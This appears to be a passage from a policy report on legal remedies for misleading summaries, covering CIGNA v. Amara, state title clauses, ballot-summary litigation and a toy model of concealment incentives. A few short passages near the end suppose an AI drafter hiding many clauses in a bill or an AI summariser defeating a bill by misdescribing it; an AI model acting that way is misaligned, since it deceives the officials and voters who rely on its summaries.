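The U.S. Supreme Court reconsidered the rule in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), a dispute over the pension plan of CIGNA, a US insurer. Until 1998 the plan paid retired employees an annuity, a fixed yearly income for life based on salary and length of service. CIGNA replaced it with individual accounts. Each year it would pay between 3 and 8.5 per cent of an employee's salary into the account and add interest. It would also make an opening deposit for the pension already earned.

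In a November 1997 newsletter, CIGNA told employees that the new plan would "significantly enhance" its retirement programme, that the company would save no money from the change, and that the opening deposit represented the full value of what they had earned. But the new plan saved $10 million a year, though CIGNA later said it had spent the money on other employee benefits.

The deposit was too small in several ways. It ignored the right under the old plan to retire at 55 on a slightly reduced pension. Janice Amara, for whom the case is named, had earned a pension of $1,833 a month from that age, but her deposit would have bought only $900 a month. CIGNA also reduced each deposit, by about a tenth for a 32-year-old, to reflect the chance that the employee would die before retiring, since the new plan paid money to survivors. If interest rates fell, the account would grow more slowly and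 buy less income, a risk that CIGNA had previously carried.

The new plan guaranteed that nobody would retire with less than they had already earned, but employees could still work for years without adding to their pensions. The Court used the example of an employee who had earned an annuity of $11,667 a year by 1998. If interest rates were low, the opening deposit might buy only $8,000 a year. Suppose contributions from several more years of work would buy another $3,000. The account is then worth $11,000 a year, the guarantee raises this to $11,667, and the employee has gained nothing from those extra years. Pension specialists call this "wear away". The employees who sued needed six to ten years to get back to the level of benefits they had started with.

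CIGNA told its employees none of this, and the trial court found that it had misled them on purpose. Employees had asked for individual comparisons of the old and new plans, but an internal document described the company as focusing on "NOT providing employees before and after samples".

CIGNA wrote both the plan and the summaries and gained from the change. The employees match the role of ratifier less closely, because nobody asked them to vote on the plan and they accepted it by continuing to work. According to Bloomberg Law, the trial court thought the concealment had deprived them of the chance to protest in time or to leave for an employer with a better pension.

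In 2008 the court ordered CIGNA to change the guarantee so that employees would receive the whole pension they had earned under the old plan, plus the amount that later contributions bought under the new one. The employee in the example would get $11,667 plus $3,000, or $14,667 a year.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The trial court had relied on a section of ERISA that lets members recover benefits due under the terms of their plan. The U.S. Department of Justice sided with the employees, arguing in a brief that those who showed likely harm should receive what the summary promised unless the employer proved that the discrepancy was harmless. In May 2011 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a summary's contents are terms of the plan. SCOTUSblog's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* records that all eight participating justices agreed with the result, which sent the case back to the lower courts.

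Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, began with the statute's wording, which requires administrators to inform members of their rights "under the plan". This suggests that the information is not itself part of the plan. He also noted that ERISA lets the sponsor set the terms and has the administrator describe them. If descriptions were binding, an administrator could change the plan by misdescribing it. CIGNA held both roles, but in other plans different bodies hold them.

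This objection applies well beyond pensions. If the council's clerk summarises the water bill, an override rule lets the clerk's mistake change the law. One could answer that the councillors voted for what the clerk described, so the summary is better evidence of what they meant to approve. That answer is much weaker if some of them had read the bill.

Breyer also feared that if summaries were binding, administrators would "sacrifice simplicity and comprehensibility" and describe plans in the language of lawyers. He compared his own account of the facts with the trial court's opinions, which ran to 109 pages. He wrote that his account would have been far longer if he had needed to include every qualification that a drafter might fear to omit.

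The Court left employees other remedies. A different section of ERISA allows "appropriate equitable relief", meaning the kinds of remedies that courts of equity historically provided, and Breyer discussed three. In reformation, a court rewrites the plan to correct the effect of fraud or mistake. Estoppel holds the company to its statement as if it were true, but only for an employee who relied on the statement to their detriment. Surcharge makes the administrator pay for a loss that its breach of duty caused, and the employee must prove actual harm but not reliance.

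Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that summaries are not plan terms and would have decided only that. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, he regarded the discussion of remedies as unnecessary to the decision. If he was right, that discussion did not bind lower courts.

### The outcome for CIGNA's employees

When the case returned to the trial court, the employees won the same benefits through reformation. The Second Circuit upheld the order in *Amara v. CIGNA Corp* (2014) under a principle of contract law. If one party misleads the other about a written agreement through fraud or similar misconduct, a court may rewrite the agreement to match what the innocent party was led to expect. The employees had to prove the fraud and their own mistake by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. They did not have to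 prove a separate financial loss.

CIGNA argued that a court should reform a pension plan only to match the intentions of the employer that created it, and that it had never intended to pay the larger benefits. The Second Circuit objected that this rule would let courts correct a plan when the employer was mistaken but not when it had deceived its employees. CIGNA also argued that some employees had lost nothing, but the court still regarded them as victims, because the deception had kept them from planning properly for retirement and from warning colleagues who stood to lose more.

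For these employees, reformation had the same effect as an override. But the court emphasised that the case did not involve a mere error in describing a plan. It left open what would happen if the sponsor and the administrator were different bodies, or if there was no proof of fraud or similar misconduct by both. Before 2011, an employee in the Third Circuit could win by showing that the summary conflicted with the plan, but an employee who seeks reformation now has to prove fraud or a mistake that both parties shared.

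The employees sued in December 2001 and waited many years for their money. According to the Second Circuit's 2022 ruling in *Amara v. CIGNA Corp*, CIGNA had recalculated benefits for about 27,000 people by the end of 2018. By late February 2019 it had paid nearly $30 million in overdue benefits to more than 8,900 of them, an average of a little over $3,000 each. Others were due higher pensions in future. The overdue payments equal about three years of CIGNA's original savings, not counting the cost of the higher future pensions.

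Some employees doubted CIGNA's calculations and asked for an accounting or further disclosure of documents. In April 2026 the Second Circuit upheld another refusal in *Amara v. Cigna Corp* (2026). Sessions (2026) remarked in *Your ERISA Watch* that many benefits lawyers might not know the case was still going.

Other employees have sought the remedies Breyer described. Covington's *Reformation Claim May Proceed Despite Clear Plan Terms, Sixth Circuit Holds* (2015) reports an increase in suits over mismatches between plans and summaries. In one, the Sixth Circuit let a Chrysler retiree pursue reformation even though the plan's terms were clear.

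But the Sixth Circuit has since rejected surcharge as a remedy under this part of ERISA. Sessions describes the effect on a claim against Meijer, a grocery chain that charged employees who used tobacco an extra $20 a week for health cover. The trial court allowed a claim that Meijer's benefits guides had failed to mention that employees could avoid the charge on a doctor's recommendation. To recover the money, though, the employee must trace it to a specific fund. That could be difficult if Meijer mixed it with other money, so an employee in that circuit can now prove a material omission and still recover nothing.

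### Whether binding summaries become harder to read

Breyer offered no measurements to support his prediction about lawyers' language. The 2011 rule change should provide a rough test. If he was right, summaries from the years when they were binding should be longer and more technical than later ones.

The older summaries do fit the prediction. *How Readable Are Summary Plan Descriptions For Health Care Plans?* (2006), from the Employee Benefit Research Institute, tested the summaries of 40 health plans and found that many presented important information at a reading level that may have been too high for the average member. In evidence to a working group for the U.S. Department of Labor's *Health and Welfare Benefit Plans Communications* (2005), plan administrators agreed that it had become almost impossible to write a summary the average member could understand. A benefits executive at SBC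 Communications blamed the combination of official rules and attempts to reduce the risk of litigation.

Comparable readability tests of summaries written after 2011 are hard to find, as are figures that track the summaries' length over time. Three federal agencies were due to report to Congress by 29 December 2025 on how well retirement plan disclosures work, but their study was not designed to isolate the effect of the 2011 ruling.

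The available accounts suggest little improvement. In 2025, Wiedenbeck still described plan summaries as complex, technical documents that members cannot understand. According to PLANSPONSOR's *The Do’s and Don’ts for Simplifying SPDs*, some administrators still feared that a simpler summary would leave something out and lead to a lawsuit. Karas (2016), however, in *CIGNA v. Amara and ERISA Claims for Faulty Summary Plan Descriptions*, urged employers to summarise their plans instead of restating them, and to compare each summary with the plan before sending it out.

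Several pressures make summaries longer regardless of whether they count as part of the plan. Pratt (2012), in *Summary Plan Descriptions After Amara*, attributes much of the length to the many items ERISA requires, which typically take at least 15 pages to cover for even a simple retirement plan. He also noted that courts had often faulted administrators for inaccurate or incomplete summaries, but he knew of no case in which an administrator had lost because a summary was too hard to understand. According to *Making Employee Health Benefits Understandable*, courts tend to judge the wording for health plans by an objective standard, so administrators prefer comprehensive, unambiguous language to language that suits their own members.

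A careful administrator therefore has good reason to add paragraphs to a summary and almost none to remove them. Making the summary binding probably adds to that pressure, as Breyer plausibly argued. But removing binding force does not seem to have made summaries simple, because administrators can still face claims over what they leave out. The EU's telecoms summary is part of the contract, but its template limits it to one to three pages, which leaves some terms to other documents.

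The employees' side can also reply that an unreliable simple summary is worse than a reliable complex one. CIGNA's newsletter was easy to read, so its readers believed they understood the change and had no reason to seek advice. Readers of a difficult but accurate document at least know that it is difficult, and can ask a union, a lawyer or a better-informed colleague. If the summary is binding, as it was in the Third Circuit, it protects even members who never opened it.

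This is a strong reply where the aim is to get people the pension they were promised, but a weaker one where they have a decision to make. An employee who cannot follow the summary cannot use it to decide whether to change jobs, and a councillor who cannot follow it will learn about clause 212 only after the vote. A drafter can also use length to hide a clause. If a 60-page summary mentions clause 212 accurately on page 47, it does not diverge from the text, so an override rule does not apply, even though hardly any councillor will have noticed the clause. ERISA's regulations try to prevent this by forbidding administrators to obscure restrictions or make them seem unimportant. A binding summary of a bill would need a similar rule, or a limit on its length.

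All this evidence concerns human drafters. An AI drafter could add qualifications to a summary with almost no effort, so the pressure to write longer summaries might be greater. But it could shorten a summary just as easily if whoever set its task rewarded clarity.

Wiedenbeck considers how to make administrators care about clarity without discouraging employers from offering plans. He argues that just adding liability for unclear summaries would not work while administrators also remain liable for incomplete ones. One of his proposals would protect administrators who make a reasonable attempt to balance clarity and completeness. Another would standardise the disclosure of key terms, as US law does for consumer loans. He also discusses language models that might eventually write an accurate, simple summary for each member on demand. He expects every option to be costly.

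Summaries produced on demand would create a problem for an override rule. A plan with 27,000 members could have 27,000 different summaries, and two colleagues with the same job and salary might receive different promises. The administrator would have to keep a copy of every summary, and a court might have to decide whether a faulty summary changed the plan for one member or for everybody.

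## Rules that void a measure when its title or summary misleads

When a pension summary left out a restriction, most US courts found no conflict between the summary and the plan, and enforced the restriction. A rule that voids the measure can address an omission more directly, because the court asks whether the title or summary disclosed the provision. Georgia has had such a rule for the titles of its laws since 1798, and courts in several states apply one to ballot summaries.

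### The Yazoo Act and title clauses

In January 1795 Georgia's legislature passed the Yazoo Act, as it came to be known, which sold about 35 million acres of western land, in what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to four companies for $500,000. Most of the legislators who voted for the sale held shares in the companies. The act's title referred to paying the state's former troops and supporting its frontier settlements, but did not mention a sale. In *McFarlin v. Board of Drainage Commissioners*, a Georgia Supreme Court ruling, Hill (1922) quotes an earlier judge who wrote that the act "was smuggled through the legislature" under this title.

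That judge described the story as "traditionary history", and the title may have mattered less than he supposed. Legislators with shares in the companies knew what they were voting for, so the title would have been more useful for hiding the act's contents from everyone else. A new legislature repealed the act in 1796, but the companies had already resold much of the land. In Fletcher v. Peck (1810), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take it back from the later buyers.

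Georgia's 1798 constitution barred any law from containing matter different from what its title expressed. James Jackson, who had led the campaign against the Yazoo land sale, urged the adoption of this rule. Most other states later adopted similar title clauses.

Georgia's courts decided early on that a breach of the clause voided only the part of the law that differed from the title, a remedy called severance. Arizona and Oklahoma wrote the same limit into their constitutions. Arizona's clause (Justia, *Article 4 Part 2 Section 13*) allows an act only one subject, which the title must express. If the act also covers a subject that the title omits, the act is "void only as to so much thereof". Oklahoma's clause (Justia, *Section V-57*) is almost identical, but it exempts general spending bills, general revenue bills and bills that adopt a whole legal code. Those bills can be very long, which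 makes them some of the best places to hide a provision.

Suppose the council in the water bill example were subject to such a rule, and the bill were titled "An act to repair the city's water pipes". A household whose water charges had risen could ask a court to strike out clause 212, on automated pricing. The court would compare the clause with the title. The household would not have to show that any councillor had relied on the title or that the drafter had meant to deceive anyone.

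In *Board of Levee Commissioners of Yazoo-Mississippi Delta v. Royal Insurance* (Smith, 1910), the Mississippi Supreme Court considered an act whose title listed only the numbers of 19 sections of the state's legal code that it would amend and two that it would repeal. Section 7 of the act also rewrote section 3832 of the code, on taxes paid by insurance companies, which the title did not list. The court held section 7 void, reasoning that a legislator should be able to learn the full scope of a bill from its title, so that nothing is concealed in the text.

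That is a worthy aim, but the ruling did little to achieve it. A legislator who read the title learned that the bill would change sections 3778, 3789 and so on. Adding "3832" would have satisfied the court, but most readers would have learned nothing about insurance companies from it.

### Titles broad enough to cover anything

The Mississippi court added that a title does not have to list the sections a bill amends. The list led to invalidation only because the title did not otherwise indicate the subject. A drafter could therefore avoid the problem by naming a general subject, such as taxes on businesses, which would have covered section 3832 and the rest of the bill.

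Georgia's courts made it even easier for an act to survive a challenge to its title. The McFarlin case concerned a 1911 act on draining swamps. Its long title described ditches, levees, pumping plants and the collection of costs, and ended with the words "and for other purposes". The act also required the county treasurer to hold the drainage money and extended his official bond, a guarantee against losses in office, to cover it. The bond's guarantors objected that the title mentioned none of this. Hill rejected the objection because somebody had to look after the money, so the provision belonged naturally to the act's main purpose. Hill also relied on an old Georgia precedent that the words "for other purposes" were enough to cover provisions the title did not list.

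The first reason is sensible, since a title cannot list every administrative detail, but the second nearly abolishes the rule. The Yazoo Act's own title, as the US Supreme Court quoted it in Fletcher v. Peck, also ended with "and for other purposes", so the precedent might have saved the act that led to the title clause. By 1877 Georgia's constitution also limited each law to one subject, which gives an objector a second argument against a hidden land sale. That limit would not help much against clause 212, because water prices and water pipes plausibly belong to one subject. If the drafter calls the bill "An act relating to water", the title is accurate but doesn't reveal what clause 212 does.

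The title of Missouri's Senate Bill 22 grew broader while the bill was before the legislature. According to the Missouri Supreme Court's account, reproduced by FindLaw, the bill began in January 2025 with a title about "ballot summaries prepared by the general assembly". Legislators then added a provision letting the attorney general appeal preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that temporarily block a law. The final title was "relating to judicial proceedings". Sean Nicholson, a political activist, challenged the act, arguing in the *Nicholson Appellant/Cross-Respondent Brief* (2025) that this title was unclear because most of the act was still about ballot summaries.

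The trial court upheld the act. In *Sean Soendker Nicholson v. State of Missouri* (2026), the Supreme Court of Missouri voided all of it, but on the ground that the addition had departed from the bill's original purpose, which the state constitution also forbids. The court did not sever the addition. According to Missourinet (2026), the state had failed to show how the legislature would have acted without it.

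A broad final title is no defence to a challenge under the original-purpose rule, because the court compares the finished bill with the bill as its sponsor introduced it. But the rule applies only to late additions. If clause 212 was in the water bill from the first draft, it was part of the original purpose.

### The Massachusetts tax cut

Courts have more to examine in a ballot summary than in a title, because a summary usually has to describe what the measure would do. In June 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts removed a proposed income tax cut from the November ballot because of one phrase in its summary.

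*Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* (Georges, 2026) sets out the tax law behind the dispute. Massachusetts has separate rates for interest and dividends, for wages and most other income, and for long-term capital gains, which are profits on assets held for more than a year. Since 2020 the state has taxed nearly all of this income at 5 per cent. The proposal would have cut the first two rates in stages to 4 per cent by 2029. Its text did not mention capital gains, but existing law sets the rate for most long-term gains equal to the rate for wages, so the proposal would have cut that too. From 2029, the tax on a $100,000 taxable gain from selling a property would have been $4,000 instead of $5,000.

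In Massachusetts the attorney general writes the summary of a citizens' proposal. This summary told voters that the law would lower the tax rate on interest and dividends, and on "personal taxable income other than interest, dividends or capital gain income", such as wages. Eight voters sued, arguing that anyone who read it would conclude that the tax on capital gains would not change.

The state constitution requires a "fair, concise summary". In earlier cases the court had held that a fair summary must not be one-sided and must give voters an intelligent idea of the measure's main outlines. An error makes the summary unfair if, in the context of the whole proposal, it is "significantly misleading" and likely to influence voters. The court gives the attorney general some leeway because summarising a law requires interpreting it.

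The attorney general argued that she had only omitted a side effect. The proposal did not amend the section on capital gains, and she had not claimed otherwise. The measure's sponsors, who joined the case to defend the summary, argued that voters would realise that "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income" merely described a tax category. If the phrase meant that the rates on those kinds of income would not change, it would contradict the previous phrase, which promised a cut for interest and dividends.

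The court thought that ordinary voters would read "other than" in its usual sense of "except for". The attorney general did not have to trace every consequence of the proposal, but if she chose to mention one, she had to get it right.

The court then had to decide whether the mistake mattered enough. In a 1981 case it had let a measure stand despite a clear error in its summary, partly because the error affected only some places and the measure's text dealt with the point correctly. In other cases it had relied on public debate and the official voter guide to make up for gaps in an incomplete summary. The court found that these reasons did not apply here. It distinguished between leaving something out and telling voters something false, and thought campaign literature was unlikely to correct a false statement from a neutral official. Voters also could not discover the mistake by reading the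 proposal, which did not mention capital gains. The sponsors conceded that the tax affected many people who sell a home as well as the very rich. The court did not require proof that the error would change the result.

This reasoning makes it safer for officials to omit an effect than to describe it, so those who want to avoid litigation have good reason to mention fewer effects. The state's official one-sentence explanations of a "yes" and a "no" vote described the cut as applying to interest, dividends and "other personal taxable income such as wages and salaries", and did not mention capital gains. If the attorney general had used those words in the summary, the objectors would have had to argue from an omission, and voters would still have been unaware of the capital gains cut.

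The Massachusetts constitution originally required the attorney general to give a "description" of each proposal, and the court recalls that this produced "very long and cumbersome statements". A later amendment required a fair, concise summary instead, which solved the problem of length but let the attorney general decide what to leave out. The long descriptions give some support to Justice Breyer's prediction, in the CIGNA pension case, that summaries with legal force would become long and hard to read, though here the cause was a duty to be complete.

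### Why the Massachusetts court would not allow a correction

The attorney general accepted that, under precedent, an unfair summary kept the measure off the ballot. The sponsors proposed that she revise the summary voluntarily, since the constitution did not expressly forbid it. The court refused because more than 85,000 people had already signed forms that carried the summary but not the text of the proposal. A new summary could inform voters in November, but it would come too late to inform the people who had signed.

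The sponsors therefore lost their measure because of someone else's error. They received the summary in September 2025 and might have asked for a correction before they began collecting signatures. But the error made the proposal look less generous to investors than it was, which may have made it more appealing to voters, so the sponsors had little reason to complain even if they noticed. Their opponents sued in late January 2026, nearly two months after the signature deadline, when a ruling against the summary would do the most damage.

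### Rewriting the summary before the vote

Other states keep the measure on the ballot and correct the summary. In 2025 Missouri's legislature proposed repealing the abortion rights that voters had added to the state constitution a year earlier. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins* (2025) reprints the legislature's summary of its proposal. The summary's six points included guaranteeing care for miscarriages, ensuring women's safety during abortions, and allowing abortions in cases of rape and incest, but none mentioned the repeal.

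A voter could have read this as an extension of abortion rights. The constitution already protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, so the cases the measure would "allow" were the few that would remain legal. The statement about rape and incest described the measure's text accurately but misled because the summary omitted the existing right. The Massachusetts distinction between false statements and omissions is hard to apply to a sentence like that.

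A judge told the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, to rewrite the summary. His first new version, a week later, used the phrase "amend Article I, section 36", and his second changed "amend" to "repeal". The judge accepted the second version, but the appeals court did not. Few voters would recognise the section number, and the repeal was still listed fourth. The court wrote its own summary, which began with the repeal of the "2024 voter-approved Amendment" and described the rights it had created. The court added that abortions after rape or incest would be legal only in the first twelve weeks. Voters rejected the measure in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'* (2026).

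The same Missouri judge later ruled on a summary that listed a measure's main provision after more attractive ones. The legislature wanted to make citizens' constitutional amendments harder to pass by requiring a majority in all eight congressional districts as well as statewide. At 2024 turnout, opponents in a single district could defeat an amendment with about 5.3 per cent of the state's votes. KCUR's *Missouri judge strips ‘ballot candy’ from plan* reports that this requirement appeared in the fourth bullet point, after three that included a ban on foreign campaign money and penalties for signature fraud. State law already contained such provisions, and the judge removed all three bullet points.

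In June 2026 Florida's legislature proposed a constitutional amendment to raise the homestead exemption, the part of a main home's value that is free of property tax. Its title was "Save Our Homes From Excessive Property Taxes", and its summary began with the claim that the amendment "benefits Florida taxpayers". The Leon County Circuit Court judge in *Save Our Voters From Misleading Ballot Language, Inc. vs. Cord Byrd* (2026) found fault with nearly every line.

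Some of the faults were slogans, but others were misstatements. Voters read that the first $250,000 of a home's value would be exempt and that the amendment would take effect in January 2027, although the exemption for that year was only $150,000. They also read that it would require a schedule for abolishing the tax on homesteads (apart from school taxes), when it only required a procedure by which local governments could choose to abolish it. The amendment was described as "ensuring funding for core services", but state estimators expected it to cost local governments $4.95 billion in its first financial year and $8.78 billion in the next.

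The judge also found a material omission in the failure to mention that the amendment would, for the first time in the constitution, give the legislature control over how cities and counties spend property tax.

One of the judge's criticisms is less convincing than others, and it shows how easily a court that corrects a summary can start arguing about the policy itself. He predicted that renters would probably pay more, because local governments would raise tax rates to recover the lost revenue and landlords would pass on the increase. But in a 2004 case that he quoted at length, Florida's Supreme Court had called such a rise "entirely speculative" and had objected to a promise of tax relief because nobody could know what local governments would do.

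Under Florida law the judge could not remove the amendment, but only order the attorney general, James Uthmeier, to correct the summary within ten days. LexBlog points out that Uthmeier had been chief of staff to Governor Ron DeSantis, who later celebrated the amendment's victory. But the judge had listed the phrases Uthmeier must not use and suggested accurate replacements for most of them, and opponents had ten days to challenge the result. The new summary was more neutral, according to WLRN's *Florida AG revises property tax amendment language after judge's ruling* (2026). The amendment passed with 62 per cent of the vote, just above the 60 per cent it needed, according to *Florida votes to slash property taxes as Amendment 3 passes* (Commander, 2026).

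The Missouri abortion measure failed with a corrected summary, and the Florida tax measure passed with one. We cannot tell from either result how people would have voted on the original wording. But the Florida result shows that a measure can still pass after its summary is corrected, which makes it easier for a court to order a correction.

Florida has been less lenient with citizens' proposals than with the legislature's. In the 2004 case, the state's Supreme Court removed a political committee's proposal to double the homestead exemption to $50,000 from the ballot because its summary claimed that the change "provides property tax relief". The legislature's summary in 2026 was at least as misleading, but the legislature kept its measure under a protection it had given itself in 2011, the year after courts struck several of its proposals from the ballot.

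Rewriting depends on somebody suing in time, although courts can move fast. Guido (2026), in *Idaho Supreme Court rules state officials must re-write abortion initiative ballot statements*, describes a case that took eight days from lawsuit to ruling. Idaho officials had told voters that existing law allowed abortion to "protect the life" of the mother, but the law has a narrower exception, permitting it only to prevent her death. The court ruled on a Friday, a week before the deadline for sending ballots overseas. It had no power to write a replacement, so it gave the officials until five o'clock on Saturday to write one.

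### Cancelling a vote that has begun or finished

Utah's Supreme Court ruled in July 2024 that legislators could not freely undo laws that citizens had passed to reform their government. The legislature responded with Amendment D, which would have let it amend or repeal any law that citizens passed. Legislative leaders wrote the ballot question, which asked whether to "strengthen the initiative process". A judge declared the amendment void in September because of this wording and because the legislature had not published the text in newspapers, as the constitution required. The Supreme Court agreed two weeks later. By then counties were printing their ballots, so Amendment D still appeared on them in November, but votes on it did not count.

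Here the party that wrote the misleading question also stood to benefit from the measure, and it lost the measure. That result is more fitting than the one in Massachusetts, where the sponsors had not written the summary.

Some courts have gone further and annulled a completed vote. In 1998 nearly 73 per cent of Florida's voters approved an amendment that the summary presented as preserving the death penalty. The amendment replaced the state constitution's ban on punishments that were cruel *or* unusual with the narrower federal ban on punishments that are cruel *and* unusual. This change applied to every kind of sentence, and the summary did not make clear that voters would be giving up a protection. In Armstrong v. Harris (2000) the state's Supreme Court annulled the result by four votes to three. The 2026 Florida order quotes its reasoning that the ballot must represent an amendment accurately,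 or else "voter approval would be a nullity". The legislature tried again in 2002, and about 70 per cent of voters approved.

The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Quinton Lucas v. Missouri Secretary of State John R. Ashcroft* (2024) concerned a November 2022 amendment, on which Missouri voted again in 2024. The amendment let the state require Kansas City to spend at least 25 per cent of its general revenue on the police, up from 20. In the ballot's summary of the state auditor's cost report, voters read that state and local governments expected "no additional costs or savings". The city had warned that the change might cost other departments up to $38.7 million, according to Salina Post (2024). The state replied that the city was already voluntarily spending the required share on the police, so the amendment only took away its choice. But a council that must spend the money on the police can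 no longer move it elsewhere when it needs to.

The state also argued that Quinton Lucas, the city's mayor, was too late, because Missouri law lets people challenge a ballot summary before the election. The court held that they may also do so afterwards, as long as no court has already decided the point. It found the cost summary misleading enough to cast doubt on the result and ordered a new vote.

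Calacal (2024) reports in *Missouri Voters Again Tell Kansas City to Increase Police Funding* that the amendment passed again in August 2024, but with 51 per cent support, down from 63. The certified count in Ballotpedia's *Missouri Allow Legislature to Require a City to Increase Funding* is 549,919 to 525,657. The two votes are about as close as real elections come to an experiment on a misleading summary, but the comparison is weak because the second vote took place at a summer primary, with different voters and nearly two more years of publicity. The Missouri figures suggest that a false statement about cost can win a measure many votes, but we cannot say how many of the twelve points were due to it. In Florida, by contrast, support had barely changed between 1998 and 2002.

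In February 2016 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end a tax penalty on married couples, with 50.8 per cent against. The government had opposed the proposal, and its official booklet put the number of two-earner couples who paid the penalty at about 80,000. Two years later it admitted that the true figure was about 454,000. In April 2019 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote, the first time it had done so for a national referendum. It gave weight to both the size of the error and the narrow margin. Florida's court, by contrast, had annulled a measure approved by a wide margin, reasoning that people cannot approve what the ballot misdescribes.

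Annulment gave the sponsors of the Swiss proposal only the chance of another vote, and they withdrew the proposal in 2020. Voiding a vote removes what the author of a misleading summary gained if the summary helped a measure pass, but if it helped defeat one, the existing law stays in place, as the opponents wanted.

Courts are reluctant to annul the results of a vote. In April 2025 the Supreme Court of Missouri refused to overturn Proposition A, which voters had approved the previous November. It found the summaries neither misleading nor inaccurate enough to cast doubt on the result. By the time a court hears such a case, the measure may already be in force, and the court has to weigh voters' right to accurate information against the majority's vote for the measure.

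### When the summary's author opposes the measure

In several states an official summarises citizens' proposals, and the official may oppose them. In 2023 Missouri's secretary of state, Jay Ashcroft, had to summarise six versions of a proposal to protect abortion rights. He wrote that they would allow "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions, from conception to live birth". All six versions let the state regulate abortion to some degree, and five expressly allowed laws restricting it after a fetus became viable or after 24 weeks. An appeals court found the summaries "replete with politically partisan language", as quoted by the ACLU of Missouri, and new wording replaced them.

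The campaign went to court again over a separate description that Ashcroft's office wrote for voters, and a judge found that one misleading too (ABC News, *Missouri judge says abortion-rights measure summary penned by GOP official is misleading*). The measure passed in 2024 with just under 52 per cent of the vote, so a hostile summary would not have had to change many votes to defeat it.

Missouri's legislature then passed Senate Bill 22, the act with the expanding title, to make it harder for courts to intervene. According to KCUR (2026), it gave the secretary of state three chances to revise a faulty summary before a judge could rewrite it. Missouri also ends any challenge that the courts have not finally decided within 180 days. In the 2025 abortion case, the appeals court heard arguments after 154 days. Hoskins argued for another attempt at the summary, but the court refused, partly because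 sending the case back would probably have used up the remaining 26 days. An official might have kept a summary's faults by writing three slightly different bad versions and letting the 180 days run out.

The Supreme Court voided the act in January 2026. A week later, an appeals court rewrote Hoskins's summary of a citizens' proposal to stop public money from going to private schools, States Newsroom reports.

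If Missouri voided measures for misleading summaries, as Massachusetts does, a hostile official could defeat a measure without persuading voters. The official could put a serious error in the summary, let the sponsors collect signatures, and wait for an opponent to sue. Nothing in the Massachusetts case suggests that the attorney general did this. But the court removed the proposal without asking why she had made the mistake, and it would presumably do the same if a mistake were deliberate. Sponsors could prevent this by checking the summary before they print any forms, provided they have a quick way to get it corrected.

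All the authors in these cases were human, but a council that used one AI system to draft its bills and another to summarise them would run the same risk under a nullity rule. The second system, or whoever controlled it, could defeat a bill by describing it badly.

One way to limit the abuse is to make the remedy depend on who wrote the summary. A court could void the measure if the drafter wrote the summary, as in Utah, but could only correct the summary if an independent official wrote it. This rule would have protected the Massachusetts sponsors from the attorney general's error if the court had accepted the existing signatures as valid.

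But a drafter with a friend in the office that writes the summary could exploit that arrangement. The friend would write a misleading summary, and the worst that could happen to the measure would be a correction. A court could instead look at who stood to gain from the divergence, but that is not always obvious. The Massachusetts summary, which the sponsors did not write, hid a tax cut for investors. This probably helped the sponsors while they were collecting signatures, but they eventually lost the measure because of it.

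## How each rule changes the gain from concealment

Suppose a water company drafts the council's water bill and its summary, and has to decide whether to mention clause 212 in the summary. A simple model can show how each kind of rule would affect that decision. The model is original to this report and uses made-up numbers, so it compares the rules under stated assumptions but does not estimate their real effects.

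### The company's choice

Let G be the value of clause 212 to the company and V the value to it of the rest of the bill, both in millions of dollars. Suppose the automated system would earn the company an extra $10 million over ten years, so G = 10, and the company expects $30 million in profit from repairing the pipes, so V = 30. Assume that if the summary disclosed clause 212, the council would strike it out and approve the rest, leaving the company with V. The gain from concealment is the amount by which the company's expected payoff from hiding the clause exceeds V.

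Let p be the chance that somebody finds the divergence, here 0.4. Let t be the share of the value that the company has taken by the time of discovery and can keep. If the discovery comes after two and a half of the ten years, t = 0.25. Let L be the penalty the company pays under a liability rule if somebody finds the divergence, here $20 million.

With no rule, and assuming that the council does not repeal the clause, the company keeps all of G. Its gain is 10.

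Under an override rule that covers omissions, the company loses the remaining value of clause 212 if somebody finds it, so it expects to keep G(1 − p(1 − t)), which is 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.75) = 7. Severance gives the same result.

Under a liability rule, the company keeps the clause, and its expected gain is G − pL, or 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2.

Under full nullity, discovery ends the whole bill, and the company loses what remains of both G and V. Its expected gain is G − p(1 − t)(G + V), or 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. Because this is negative, the company would do better to disclose the clause.

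The table gives these results in millions of dollars. It also shows what happens if the company has taken nine-tenths of the value before anyone finds the clause, and if it expects only $5 million from the repairs.

| Rule | Expected gain from concealment | t = 0.25, V = 30 | t = 0.9, V = 30 | t = 0.25, V = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | G | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Override or severance | G(1 − p(1 − t)) | 7 | 9.6 | 7 |
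| Liability | G − pL | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full nullity | G − p(1 − t)(G + V) | −2 | 8.4 | 5.5 |

### Why an override does not deter on its own

An override takes away only what the company would not have had if it had disclosed the clause. Even if discovery were certain and immediate, the company would end up with V, the same as if it had disclosed. If it has any chance of escaping discovery, or of profiting before discovery, it stands to gain by concealing the clause.

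The company also has no reason to stop at one clause. Suppose it spreads the $10 million over ten clauses worth $1 million each, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of discovery. Under an override rule, it still expects to keep $7 million. Under full nullity, this would be reckless, because there is a 99.4 per cent chance that somebody finds at least one of the clauses, and finding any one would void the whole bill. An AI drafter could presumably write ten such clauses with little more effort than one.

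This result assumes that the council would reject the clause if it were disclosed. If clause 212 had an 80 per cent chance of being accepted when disclosed, disclosing it would be worth $8 million on average, more than the $7 million from hiding it under an override rule. An override can therefore deter a drafter from hiding a provision that would probably pass anyway, though the drafter has little reason to hide such a provision.

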